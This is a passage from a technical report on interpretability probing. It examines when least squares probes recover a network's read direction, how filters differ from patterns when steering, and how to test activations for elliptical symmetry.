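| s³ | (103, 4) | 42.8° | x₁ |

The reason is easiest to see if we rewrite the two weights:

w₁ = E[g(x₂ + 10) − g(x₂ − 10)] / 20,

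w₂ = E[g(x₁ + 1) − g(x₁ − 1)] / 2.

Each weight is the curve's average slope over the feature's full swing, which is the rise divided by the width. A saturating curve like the sign function or tanh rises almost entirely near zero, so its average slope over a swing of 20 is shallow, and least squares underweights the rare large feature. A cubic gets steeper away from zero, so its average slope is much greater over the wide swing than the narrow one, and least squares overweights the rare large feature. The function tanh(s/20) is nearly straight over the whole range, so both swings give nearly the same slope. The ReLU, max(s, 0), gives both features the same slope here only because they are symmetric around zero.

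Goldstein and Wei (2016), in *Non-Gaussian Observations in Nonlinear Compressed Sensing via Stein Discrepancies*, use a general version of this argument. For any variable a with mean 0 and variance 1 there is exactly one companion distribution, that of a*, for which

E[a f(a)] = E[f′(a*)]

for every sufficiently smooth f. Least squares thus gives each independent feature its true weight multiplied by an average slope of g, and it takes that average with the feature replaced by its companion. The companion of x₁ is uniform between −10 and 10, and that of x₂ is uniform between −1 and 1, so the two features sample the slope in different places. A Gaussian is its own companion, and no other distribution is. For Gaussian features, all the averages coincide and the weights come out proportional to u.

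For independent coordinates with a common distribution, Goldstein and Wei bound the error by 2α plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. α is the bias of least squares with unlimited data, so collecting more inputs does not reduce it. The bias is zero if g is linear or the coordinates are Gaussian, and otherwise they bound it in terms of the distance between a and its companion. Slightly contaminated Gaussian coordinates therefore produce only a small bias.

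This failure can occur without extreme values. Let both features be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let u = (2, 1), and let the output be the sign of the reading. The output always equals x₁, so least squares returns (1, 0), which is 26.6° from u. No method could do better on these data, because every u with positive entries and a larger first entry produces the same outputs. Goldstein and colleagues likewise cite the sign function as a case where recovery can be impossible without symmetry.

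The error in the restaurant example would be hard to notice from accuracy, because the sign of the probe's score, 0.10x₁ + 0.99x₂, agrees with the model's answer on all six possible inputs. Yet the probe implies that 9.9 units of x₁ offset one unit of x₂, while the model gives the two features equal weight. The data are part of the problem, since six points cannot identify u when g is unknown. But if both features also varied slightly and continuously, and the model used tanh(s), the data would identify u, and least squares would still miss it by about the same angle.

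### Why sparse features are unlikely to form an ellipse

Many interpretability researchers model an activation as a sum of features. Each feature contributes a number times its own write direction, and most of these numbers are zero on any given input. Activations built this way need not follow an elliptical distribution, for two reasons.

In an elliptical distribution, the values of w·h have the same shape for every w, apart from their scale. With sparse features, the shape depends on w. If w isolates one feature, most values are zero and a few are large, but if w mixes small amounts of hundreds of features, the distribution is close to a bell curve.

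In an elliptical distribution with heavy tails, a long vector tends to have large values in many entries at once, but a review that mentions food poisoning need not be extreme in any other respect. If the features are independent, their joint distribution can be elliptical only if it is Gaussian, a classical result usually credited to Maxwell. This result doesn't cover correlated features, but they would need a very particular kind of dependence to be elliptical. How real activations are distributed has to be measured.

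Luo and Guo (2023), in *Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution*, conclude that Hall and Li's result for random directions often does not apply, because high-dimensional methods commonly assume that only a few variables matter. The same objection holds for a layer that reads two or three features out of thousands.

The harm from the asymmetry depends on what else the layer reads. The linearity condition holds exactly if the layer reads a single feature that is independent of the others. When it reads many features, the others add variation that smooths the curve. In the restaurant example, suppose other features add independent Gaussian variation with standard deviation 10 to the reading, and the output is still the sign of the reading. The balance between x₁ and x₂ in the probe is then off by 4.4°, compared with 39.2° without the added variation. Least squares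 is most likely to go wrong when a strongly curved output depends on a few features of very different size or frequency.

Even then, the probe's weights have a meaning. Take a feature that is either off (0) or on (some value A) and independent of the rest. If the features' write directions are linearly independent, least squares gives it a weight of

(E[y | on] − E[y | off]) / A.

This is the average change in the output, per unit of the feature, when the feature switches on. A researcher who wants to know what a feature does when it appears might prefer it to the entry of u. But it is not the later layers' sensitivity to the feature, and a vector of such weights generally doesn't point along the read direction.

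### Clusters and contrastive prompts

Researchers often fit probes on contrastive prompts, such as pairs of reviews that differ only in whether they say "loved" or "hated". They design these prompts to separate the activations, which form two clusters if this works. Differences in topic, language or prompt template can also create clusters.

Suppose the inputs fall into two classes, with a share p in class 1. Suppose also that the activations within each class are Gaussian with the same covariance W, that the class means differ by Δμ, and that the overall mean is zero. Luo and Guo derive the average activation at each reading for any mixture whose components satisfy the linearity condition. For two classes, their result becomes the following.

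1. Within class i, the average activation at reading s lies on a straight line, μᵢ + (s − u·μᵢ)b, where b = Wu / (uᵀWu).
2. The overall average weights the two lines by the probability that an input with reading s belongs to each class. Call this probability π(s) for class 1.
3. The class means are (1 − p)Δμ and −pΔμ. Substituting them gives

E[h | u·h = s] = s·b + (π(s) − p)(Δμ − (u·Δμ)b).

The first term is a straight line, so the linearity condition holds only if the second is linear in s as well. If the two classes have different average readings, π(s) follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, which is not linear. The vector that multiplies it must then be zero, which means that Δμ is proportional to Wu. If the two classes have the same average reading, then u·Δμ = 0, π(s) equals p everywhere, and the term vanishes. So the condition holds only if

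Δμ is proportional to Wu, or u·Δμ = 0.

The requirement that Δμ be proportional to Wu means that u is parallel to W⁻¹Δμ, the direction that best separates the two classes. Under the alternative, u·Δμ = 0, the difference between the class means does not affect the model's reading. A model that reads the difference between the classes along with something else satisfies neither condition.

With two such clusters, the least squares vector is always a combination of u and the class separator W⁻¹Δμ. Suppose W is the identity, the two classes are of equal size with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the model outputs the sign of h₁ + h₂. The separator then points along (1, 0), and least squares returns (0.38, 0.21), which is tilted 16.3° from u toward the separator. With the means at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the model's output is almost the same as the class label, and least squares returns (0.23, 0.01),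 which is 42.5° from u and nearly parallel to the separator. With the means back at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and a cubic output, the probe is tilted 12.2° from u, away from the separator.

Clusters with different covariances can also break the proof. One of Luo and Guo's examples has two equally large Gaussian clusters centred at +2 and −2 along the reading, with a second variable that correlates with the reading at +0.5 in one cluster and −0.5 in the other. As the reading rises, the average of the second variable follows a V. In another example, the centres are at ±0.2 and the curve is approximately a parabola.

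### Statistical remedies and what they require

Capping and rescaling are meant to stabilise estimates, and their guarantees assume elliptical symmetry. On data without that symmetry, they can reduce or increase the probe's error. In the restaurant example, rescaling each activation to length one brings the probe within about 0.1° of u when the output is the sign of the reading, but increases the error from 42.8° to 44.9° when the output is cubic. A researcher who does not know g cannot tell which case applies.

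Luo and Guo use a 2012 result by Ma and Zhu to describe the choice among the other remedies. To recover u, it is enough to correctly model either the average activation at each reading or the average output at each reading. Plain least squares amounts to assuming that the average activation follows a straight line as the reading changes, which is false in the examples above. The remedies below change the data until the straight line fits, replace the line with a better model, or use the slope of the output instead.

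**Changing the data.** *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* suggests choosing inputs with symmetry in mind. For a sentiment probe, this might mean adding lukewarm and mixed reviews to the glowing and scathing ones. Cook and Nachtsheim instead weight the inputs so that the weighted sample looks elliptical. This is legitimate because weights that depend only on h leave the average output at each h unchanged. But weighting cannot add inputs where there are none, so two well-separated clusters stay separate. Li and Dong (2009), in *Dimension reduction for nonelliptically distributed predictors*, add that the weighting method takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, and that it tries to correct every departure from symmetry when only some affect the estimate.

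Statisticians also transform each variable separately until its distribution looks Gaussian. Li and Dong object that well-behaved individual variables, and even well-behaved pairs, do not guarantee a straight line along a u that mixes many of them. In probing, a weighted sum of transformed entries is also no longer a direction in the original activation space.

**Fitting within clusters.** If the clusters share a covariance and the researcher knows which cluster each input belongs to, they can fix the problem by subtracting each cluster's mean from its activations and outputs, then running least squares on what remains. In the example with means at ±2 and the sign output, this gives the correct weights, proportional to (1, 1). With means at ±4, the output hardly varies within a cluster, and the signal is about 20 times weaker.

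Luo and Guo handle unknown clusters with different covariances by fitting a mixture model, running sliced inverse regression within each component and combining the directions they find. They say least squares can be adjusted similarly. Fitting the clusters separately also helps with curves like s², which plain least squares misses on symmetric data. With clusters centred at −2 and +2, the curve mostly falls in one and rises in the other, so each fit recovers the direction even though the two slopes cancel in the pooled data. The method requires each cluster to satisfy the linearity condition, and estimates of each cluster's inverse covariance become inaccurate in high dimensions.

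Li and Dong drop the linearity condition and let the average activation given u·h, E[h | u·h], follow a curve. They look for a u such that, among the inputs that produce any given output, the average activation equals the average of E[h | u·h]. The true u always satisfies this equation, even when E[h | u·h] is not linear. However, the researcher has to supply a family of curves flexible enough to contain E[h | u·h], and the search can get stuck in a local optimum because the objective is not convex.

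The average gradient of a single-index output is parallel to u for any distribution of activations, as long as the average slope is not zero. Statisticians who have only data must estimate that gradient. Local linear regression estimates it within small neighbourhoods, but in thousands of dimensions even neighbouring points are far apart. Luo and Guo note that such methods quickly lose consistency as the dimension grows. Methods based on the score function (the gradient of the log density of the activations) avoid neighbourhoods, but Wei points out that they require the researcher to know the distribution.

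A network makes this easier because researchers can run its later layers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the exact gradient at any input. In the restaurant example with tanh(s), the gradient at (0, 1) is 0.42 times (1, 1), so a single ordinary review gives the read direction. At (10, 1) the curve is flat and the gradient practically vanishes, and for the sign function it is zero wherever it exists. A researcher can get around this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every activation and regressing the output on the noise. The regressor is then Gaussian by construction, so Stein's lemma applies whatever the distribution of the original activations, and the fitted vector is parallel to u even for the sign function. This method requires intervening on the network, and the noisy activations may be unlike any the network produces on its own.

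## Why a probe trained on labels can point away from the feature it reads

Researchers fit most probes to labels they supply, and the recovery theorem does not cover these probes. To predict a label well, a least squares probe must pick up the concept and cancel any other activity that overlaps with it. This cancelling can turn the probe's weights well away from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes.

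### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then treated the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this confuses two vectors, the filter and the pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recording channels, while a pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In this report's terms, a label probe is a filter and the write direction is a pattern.

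One of their examples has two channels and two experimental conditions. The average of channel 1 is +1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other. Channel 2 has the same average in both, so by itself it carries no information about the condition. Channel 1 alone correlates with the condition at 0.83 and channel 2 at 0.04, while the output of the best linear classifier correlates at 0.92. Its weights are proportional to (1, 2). It puts twice as much weight on channel 2 because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding channel 2 cancels much of the noise in channel 1. Someone who used the weights to locate the signal would wrongly conclude that it is mainly in channel 2.

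A filter can be converted into its pattern by working out how the activation moves with the filter's score. Centre the activations, compute the score w·h, and regress each entry of h on that score. The slopes form the vector

a = Cov(h, w·h) / Var(w·h) = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Multiplying a filter w by the covariance matrix of h gives its pattern a, up to scale. Haufe and colleagues prove that a is the only vector for which the remainder, h − a(w·h), is uncorrelated with the score w·h. For the classifier with weights (1, 2), the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1.

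For a least squares probe, w = Σ⁻¹c, so Σw is just c, the covariance of each entry with the label. With a yes-or-no label that is a multiple of the mean difference. The Fisher discriminant, w = W⁻¹Δμ, is the class separator from the two-cluster example, and it gives the same answer. With W, Δμ and p as in that example, the total covariance is Σ = W + p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it by w gives

Σw = [1 + p(1 − p)ΔμᵀW⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

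The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is the mean difference. With a ridge penalty this is only approximately true, because the probe's pattern is c with each principal component multiplied by σ² / (σ² + λ/n), where σ² is the component's variance.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 recordings from 64 channels, with a weak signal, a strong distractor that overlapped with it, and random noise. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising the squared weights raised this to 0.76, but some channels without any signal still had large weights. Multiplying the weights by the data's covariance gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The comparison is one-sided because filters such as these weights aren't meant to resemble the pattern, and a filter that looks nothing like it can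 still be the best available detector.

Their paper also describes the reverse case, in which experimenters control the neural activity and measure its effect on behaviour. Behaviour is then what needs explaining, and the weights that predict it from the activity are the interpretable ones. A researcher studying what drives a network's output is in a similar position. The formula Σ⁻¹c gives a filter when the target is a label, but it estimates the read direction when the target is the network's output and the conditions of the recovery theorem hold.

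Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the distinction between filters and patterns to networks and point out that sparse autoencoders contain both. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that decomposes activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder is a set of filters that compute how active each feature is, and its decoder is a set of patterns used to write the features back into the activation.

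### A worked example of steering with a probe

Let z be the concept and t another feature, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

h = z(1, 0) + t(0.6, 0.8) = (z + 0.6t, 0.8t).

The two write directions have length one and a cosine of 0.6. A probe for z has to remove 0.6t from the first entry, which it can do by subtracting 0.75 times the second entry. The exact probe is therefore (1, −0.75), which is 36.9° from the write direction (1, 0).

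Now use the probe for steering. Scaled to length one it is (0.8, −0.6), and we can write that vector as a combination of the two write directions:

(0.8, −0.6) = 1.25(1, 0) − 0.75(0.6, 0.8).

One unit of steering along the probe therefore raises z by 1.25 and lowers t by 0.75, while one unit along (1, 0) raises z by 1 and leaves t unchanged. Steering along the probe raises z more because no other direction changes the reading of z as much per unit of length, but it does so partly by lowering t.

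The size of the side effect depends on how much the write directions overlap:

| Cosine between write directions | Angle from probe to write direction | Change in z per unit step | Change in t per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.05 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 36.9° | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 2.29 | −2.06 |

If the researcher scales the step so that z rises by one, t falls by the cosine. With many features, a step along z's read direction changes each other feature by the dot product of that feature's read direction with z's. A language model may have thousands of features that overlap slightly, so steering with a probe can disturb many of them at once, each by a small amount.

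Whether this matters depends on how the later layers use t. If the output depends on z alone, steering along the probe changes it by 1.25, compared with 1 for the write direction. If the output depends on z + t, the probe changes it by only 0.5. If it depends on z + 2t, the probe changes it by −0.25, so trying to add the concept lowers an output that rises with the concept. A weak or reversed steering effect therefore doesn't show that the output is independent of z, since dependence on t can also cause it.

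The angle between a probe and a read direction can mislead in the same way. Suppose a later layer computes r·h. When the concept changes by δ, the activation moves by δv and the result changes by δ(r·v). As Fel and colleagues derive, the result is therefore independent of the concept exactly when r is perpendicular to the write direction v. If r = (0.6, 0.8), r is perpendicular to the probe, but the layer computes 0.6z + t, which depends on the concept. If r = (0, 1), r has a cosine of −0.6 with the normalised probe, but the layer computes 0.8t, which does not depend on the concept. Comparing a linear layer's weights with the pattern, rather than the filter, shows whether the layer uses the concept.

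Deleting the component along the probe's direction, (0.8, −0.6), doesn't remove the concept either. It leaves (t + 0.6z)(0.6, 0.8), so if z and t are independent, a new probe could still predict z with a correlation of about 0.51. Deleting the component along (1, 0) instead leaves (0, 0.8t), which contains no information about z.

Fel and colleagues tested which direction works best for stopping a classifier from relying on a concept. They used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in a version where the background perfectly predicts the type of bird in the training data. They trained a classifier on activations from an image model and penalised its reliance on the background along a chosen direction w of length one. To choose w, they maximised

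R²(w) · V(w)^γ,

where R² is the squared correlation of w·h with the background label and V is the variance of w·h. At γ = 0 this selects the least squares direction. At γ = 1 the product is proportional to the squared covariance with the label, so the mean difference wins, and as γ grows further w turns toward the direction of greatest variance. The researchers estimated all these directions on a separate validation set.

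With the least squares direction, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Penalties along the mean difference raised both above 94%. Performance was roughly the same for γ between 1 and 2, so the mean difference is not special within that range. The low accuracy with least squares fits the algebra, since making r perpendicular to the filter does not constrain r·v. But sampling error may also have contributed, because it mainly affects the low-variance directions that least squares amplifies.

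In language models the two vectors are sometimes close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression directions with mean differences at each layer of a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine for compassion is 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it is 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, the same as the cosine between the probe and the write direction in the worked example. The paper attributes the lower value in Qwen to poorer separation of the honesty classes. High values are hard to interpret because a strong regularization penalty pulls a logistic probe toward the mean difference whatever the activations are like.

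### When the concept is confounded with another feature

So far we have assumed that z and t are unrelated in the data. Marks and Tegmark made the same assumption when they recommended the mean difference for finding a truth direction. In real text, concepts tend to occur together. Glowing reviews may also be more emphatic, for example, or true statements may be about more familiar subjects.

Keep the same two write directions, let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let z and t have correlation ρ. The least squares probe is still (1, −0.75) as long as the correlation is not perfect, because that weighted sum equals z on every input. The mean difference does change. Inputs with z = 1 now have an average t of ρ, so half the mean difference is

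(1, 0) + ρ(0.6, 0.8).

| Correlation ρ | Half the mean difference | Angle to (1, 0) | Change in t per unit of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 36.9° | −0.6 |
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 0° | 0 |
| 0.5 | (1.30, 0.40) | 17.1° | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | (1.54, 0.72) | 25.1° | 0.9 |

Steering along the mean difference moves t by ρ for each unit of z, while steering along the least squares probe moves it by −0.6 whatever the value of ρ. Steering along the mean difference therefore has the smaller side effect only if the correlation in the data is weaker than the overlap between the write directions. This is often true of carefully balanced datasets, but there is no reason to expect it of reviews scraped from the web.

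At ρ = −0.6 the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the probe and the mean difference give the same direction. That direction is 36.9° from the write direction, the one in which the concept alone moves the activation. So when the two methods agree, as they nearly do for compassion, this doesn't show that either has found the write direction.

The mean difference also depends on the scale of the other feature. Haufe and colleagues warn that brain recordings may contain a weak signal that closely tracks the condition and a much larger artefact that barely tracks it, and that the covariance pattern can then peak at the artefact. In the example, suppose t has a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1 with z. Half the mean difference becomes (2.2, 1.6), which is 36.0° from z's write direction but only 17.1° from t's. Something like this may happen in Gemma, where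 Sadeghi and Becker find that the mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers the model.

Least squares looks immune here because the activation determines z exactly. With noise it loses that protection. Add independent noise with variance 0.5 to each entry of h, and the probe's score becomes a mixture of z, t and noise:

| Correlation ρ | Weight on t relative to z, least squares | Weight on t relative to z, mean difference |
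|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Even at ρ = 0, least squares leaves some t in the score, since cancelling all of it would amplify the noise. As the correlation rises, t becomes useful evidence about z, and a probe that uses it predicts better. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for gender could learn to use the language as evidence. The table also shows that the mean difference is the worse detector in every row, so the claim that it is safer can only be about steering.

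The labels may also depend on t. If raters respond to emphasis as well as sentiment, the label may be closer to z + 0.6t than to z. In the noise-free example, that sum is the first entry of h, so least squares returns (1, 0). This is the write direction of z, but least squares returns it only because the labels are contaminated.

Researchers usually correct for this by estimating the direction on data where the concept varies independently of everything else. Fel and colleagues assume this independence in their derivation and suggest using a balanced set of contrasting examples. Two features may be perfectly confounded in the model's training data, as long as the researcher can separate them in the data used to fit the direction. If the researcher can also measure t, regressing the activations on both z and t recovers (1, 0) even when z and t correlate. Any confounder the researcher hasn't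 thought of still biases the estimate.

Correlations can also come from the system itself. Haufe and colleagues note that brain processes may occur together because of how the brain works or because of how the experimenter chose the stimuli, and that researchers cannot tell which by analysing the recordings. In a network, an earlier layer might compute t partly from z. Every natural change in the concept would then also change t, and even perfectly matched pairs of inputs would give the combined direction.

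### Theories of when reading and writing align

The angle between a read direction and a write direction depends on the coordinates, and Park and colleagues add that training does not single out any coordinates as correct. Training depends only on the next-word probabilities, which stay the same when the coordinates of the activations change, provided the vectors that score the words change to match.

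One proposal is to set the angles between concepts with a causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because the output cannot be French and Russian at once.

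In the worked example, this means finding a matrix M for which (1, 0)ᵀM(0.6, 0.8) = 0. One solution is

M = [1, −0.75; −0.75, 2.125],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying the write direction (1, 0) by M gives (1, −0.75), the exact probe. If z and t are uncorrelated, M is equal to Σ⁻¹, and the step from writing to reading is the step from pattern to filter. If they correlate, Σ⁻¹ changes with the dataset, but M doesn't have to.

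To find M without knowing the write directions, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its values on any two separable concepts are uncorrelated. We can then compute the inner product from the covariance of the word vectors, without labelled prompts. The assumption is about words drawn from the vocabulary because even separable concepts may be correlated in natural text. The theorem that unites the two kinds of vector also requires every concept to have enough separable concepts to span the whole space together with it. For Llama-2-7B that is 4,095 others, which would be hard to verify. The theorem covers only the model's last step, and only concepts with two values that we can identify from the output word.

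Saurez and colleagues claim more broadly that any feature a transformer communicates through a linear map must occupy the same subspace in every context. Their theorem assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the final word scores are linear in the activation h, and that some fixed combination of those scores gives the feature's value exactly in all contexts. Any such combination amounts to a dot product w·h. If two contexts have the same feature value, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude from this that w alone determines where the relevant information lies.

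The theorem proves less than its wording suggests. In a typical language model, the word vectors span the whole activation space, so every possible w corresponds to some combination of word scores. The assumption therefore requires only that an exact linear probe exists at the final layer, and it would hold even for a feature that the model never uses. The theorem also doesn't determine the write direction, along which the concept moves the activation. If w = (1, −0.75), the probe would be exact whether the concept moved the activation along (1, 0), (1.6, 0.8) or any other vector v with w·v = 1.

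Saurez and colleagues link reading to writing through a second result, which they call the self-reference property. Under this property, the activation of a token such as "France" points along the direction for the France feature. They support it by comparing the activations of class names with the average activations of texts that imply the class, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In four datasets on LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads gave a higher similarity for the matching class than for other classes. But this comparison uses only activations, so it tests whether a concept moves the activation consistently, not whether later layers read along the same direction.

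Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from two models that produce identical scores on every input. Let γ(x) and γ*(x) be their final activations, both with d entries, and let Λ and Λ* be the matrices that turn them into scores, so that Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x). If both matrices have rank d and the activations γ(x) span all d dimensions, the two sets of activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof is short:

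1. Since Λ* has rank d, it has a left inverse. Multiplying both sides by it gives γ*(x) = Bγ(x) for a fixed matrix B.
2. Substituting this back gives Λ*Bγ(x) = Λγ(x) for every x. The activations span the space, so Λ*B = Λ.
3. Λ has rank d, so B must have rank d too, which makes it invertible.

If the scores include bias terms, the map may also add a constant vector. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose scores nearly agree, with an error that depends on how close the score matrix is to losing rank. The result doesn't extend to earlier layers, where two models with the same outputs may compute in different ways.

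The theorem guarantees that the models are equivalent at the final layer but does not determine the angle between the read and write directions. In the worked example, the linear map that sends the two write directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1) also sends the exact probe to (1, 0), so the 36.9° gap disappears while every score stays the same. Lee and Kondor conclude that a sound family of probes should be able to produce the same scores after any such change of coordinates, as the family of linear probes can.

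Methods for choosing a probe differ in whether the probe's scores depend on the coordinates. Plain least squares gives a probe with the same scores in any coordinates. The mean difference transforms correctly as a steering vector, but its scores change when it is used as a probe. A ridge probe's scores also change, because the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector. Ridge can therefore beat least squares at finding a read direction only when the network's own coordinates happen to suit the penalty. This is possible because transformers usually rescale activations by their length between layers, and that operation depends on the coordinates.

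## Evidence gathered without intervening on the model

A researcher who can only record activations can still check the recovery theorem's assumptions and compare a probe with baselines. Recordings from transformers show extreme outliers and widely separated clusters. But most published measurements describe single entries of the activation vector, and the theorem depends on how the whole vector varies.

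### Outliers and clusters in real activations

In most transformers, a few entries of the activation are enormous on a few tokens. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) puts these massive activations at 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size within a layer and notes that they can stay nearly constant across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, from which residual connections carry them forward. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that whether a token develops them depends on a single entry of the input to one feed-forward block, and that this entry's position is fixed for a given model. Massive activations are also hard to remove by changing the architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million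 parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier formed again inside that channel, in a fixed entry on the start token. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds massive activations in every layer of image-generating transformers, where their size depends mainly on how far the generation has progressed and hardly at all on the text prompt.

The damage to a probe depends on which tokens the researcher samples. If every activation comes from the last token of a review, the data excludes the start token, and subtracting the mean removes any huge value that is the same in every sample. Pooling all tokens is riskier. Suppose one entry of the activation vector equals 1,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, while the other 4,095 entries each have variance 1. The large entry then accounts for about 71% of the total variance. If it equals 1,000 on 1.1% of tokens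 in positive reviews and 0.9% in negative ones, the mean difference along that entry is 2, which is probably larger than the effect of sentiment on any ordinary entry.

Contrastive prompts produce clusters that are far apart. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran six open-weight language models on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". They measured the separation

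s = √(ΔμᵀW⁻¹Δμ),

the distance between the two averages in units of the spread within each group, and got values from about 8 to 40. That is far enough apart to harm a probe badly, since the earlier two-cluster example in which least squares missed the read direction by 42.5° has a separation of 8.

### Why histograms of single entries settle little

The recorded activations can be arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per entry of the activation vector. The linearity condition is about how whole rows vary, but published measurements usually show a histogram of individual numbers.

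Some of these histograms show the entries of a single row. *The geometry of BERT* (2025) finds that most rows of BERT, a language model from 2018, pass a test for normality after the first normalisation step in a layer. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large when the tails are heavy. In the first block of a small transformer, it was about −0.1 for the residual stream but between 29 and 79 for the hidden units inside the block. Neither result is evidence for or against elliptical symmetry. A network whose activations were the same bell-shaped list of numbers on every input would pass a row-by-row test. But a perfectly Gaussian vector could fail it if its entries had very different variances, because the same few entries would stand out in every row.

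Other measurements describe a whole layer with one histogram, and they disagree. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes language-model hidden states as approximately Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B fail a normality test, but it also lists six layers that pass, which would leave 26. It also shows a layer whose histogram has two peaks. Even if these histograms were Gaussian, the joint distribution could have almost any shape.

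Gaussian columns wouldn't be enough either. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, point out that a weighted sum of many weakly related quantities is close to Gaussian almost regardless of their joint distribution. They reproduced an earlier study that tested image embeddings (an encoder's final activations) for Gaussianity one coordinate at a time, in groups of 250, and also found that about 99% of the tests passed. When they tested all 5,000 embeddings together, only 26% of the coordinates passed, against 96% for truly Gaussian data. The earlier study's groups were too small to detect tails this mild.

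The length of the activation can mislead in a similar way. Elliptical symmetry is a condition on the length after whitening, and a few high-variance directions can dominate the raw length. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) finds that lengths are tightly concentrated in GPT-J-6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but this does not establish elliptical symmetry. In the six image encoders Ahnouch and Elaachak studied, the raw length varied by only 2% to 7% of its average, yet the whitened length varied about six to eight times as much as it would for Gaussian data.

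### Testing the whole vector for elliptical symmetry

Whitening each activation h gives z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), which can be split into its length R and its unit direction U. *A KL-divergence based test for elliptical distribution* (2025) uses the fact that the activations are elliptically distributed exactly when R is independent of U and U is uniform on the sphere.

Comparing the data with every possible elliptical distribution is infeasible in thousands of dimensions, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). *High-Dimensional Tests for Elliptical Models via Radial–Directional Dependence* (2026) gives a practical test that checks only whether length and direction are related. It correlates the length with each coordinate of the direction, then uses the sum of these correlations to detect many small departures and the largest to detect a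 few big ones. Failing the test rules out elliptical symmetry, but data can pass without being elliptical because the direction U could still be non-uniform. Some older tests also need a finite fourth moment, according to *Conditional tests for elliptical symmetry using robust estimators* (2015), and very heavy-tailed activations might not have one.

Whitening the activations with their own sample covariance can hide the dependence the researcher is looking for. It forces the average of R²(U·v)² to equal 1 for every unit vector v, whatever the true distribution. With fewer inputs than dimensions, it also gives every activation the same length. Estimating μ and Σ on one half of the data and testing the other half avoids this problem. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's data, the correlation between an embedding's length and its alignment with the leading principal component was −0.45 for images and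 −0.27 for captions with split halves. In-sample whitening shrank both to between 0.02 and 0.06.

They also built two artificial copies of each dataset. One was Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The other was elliptical and combined the data's whitened lengths with random directions. The correlation was close to zero in both copies. An elliptical distribution has equally heavy tails along every axis, but the image embeddings did not. Their excess kurtosis was 0.54 along the principal components and 0.02 along the encoder's own entries, compared with 0.25 along both in the elliptical copy. All six encoders departed clearly from elliptical symmetry.

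Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute this to a scale factor that varies from image to image and is larger for unusual images. It multiplies all of the activation's low-variance directions at once, and least squares also amplifies these directions most.

The linearity condition could still hold despite this kind of asymmetry. If the low-variance part is symmetric around zero on every input, it averages to zero at any value of a reading that ignores it. A network that reads only the high-variance directions would then satisfy the condition if those directions are jointly elliptical. For a network that reads a low-variance direction, a large positive or negative reading suggests an unusual image, so the average along the other directions may not vary linearly with the reading.

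These encoders produce image and caption embeddings, so the results may not carry over to the middle layers of a language model that generates text. No published study appears to have tested elliptical symmetry or the linearity condition on a language model's hidden activations. This is surprising, because recorded activations already exist and the calculation is simple.

### Checking the condition along a candidate direction

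The theorem requires linearity only along the read direction, so a researcher with a candidate direction w can skip the test of the whole vector.

1. Estimate w and Σ on half of the data, and centre the activations.
2. Sort the other half by the score s = w·h, divide it into about 20 groups, and average the activations within each group.
3. Subtract the straight line s·Σw / (wᵀΣw) from these averages, and plot what remains against s along several other directions.

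A visible curve means the condition fails at w. The researcher can also check whether any other direction of the activation predicts the output within each group. If w is the read direction, the output depends on the activation only through the score, so no other direction should predict it within a group, whether or not the activations are elliptical.

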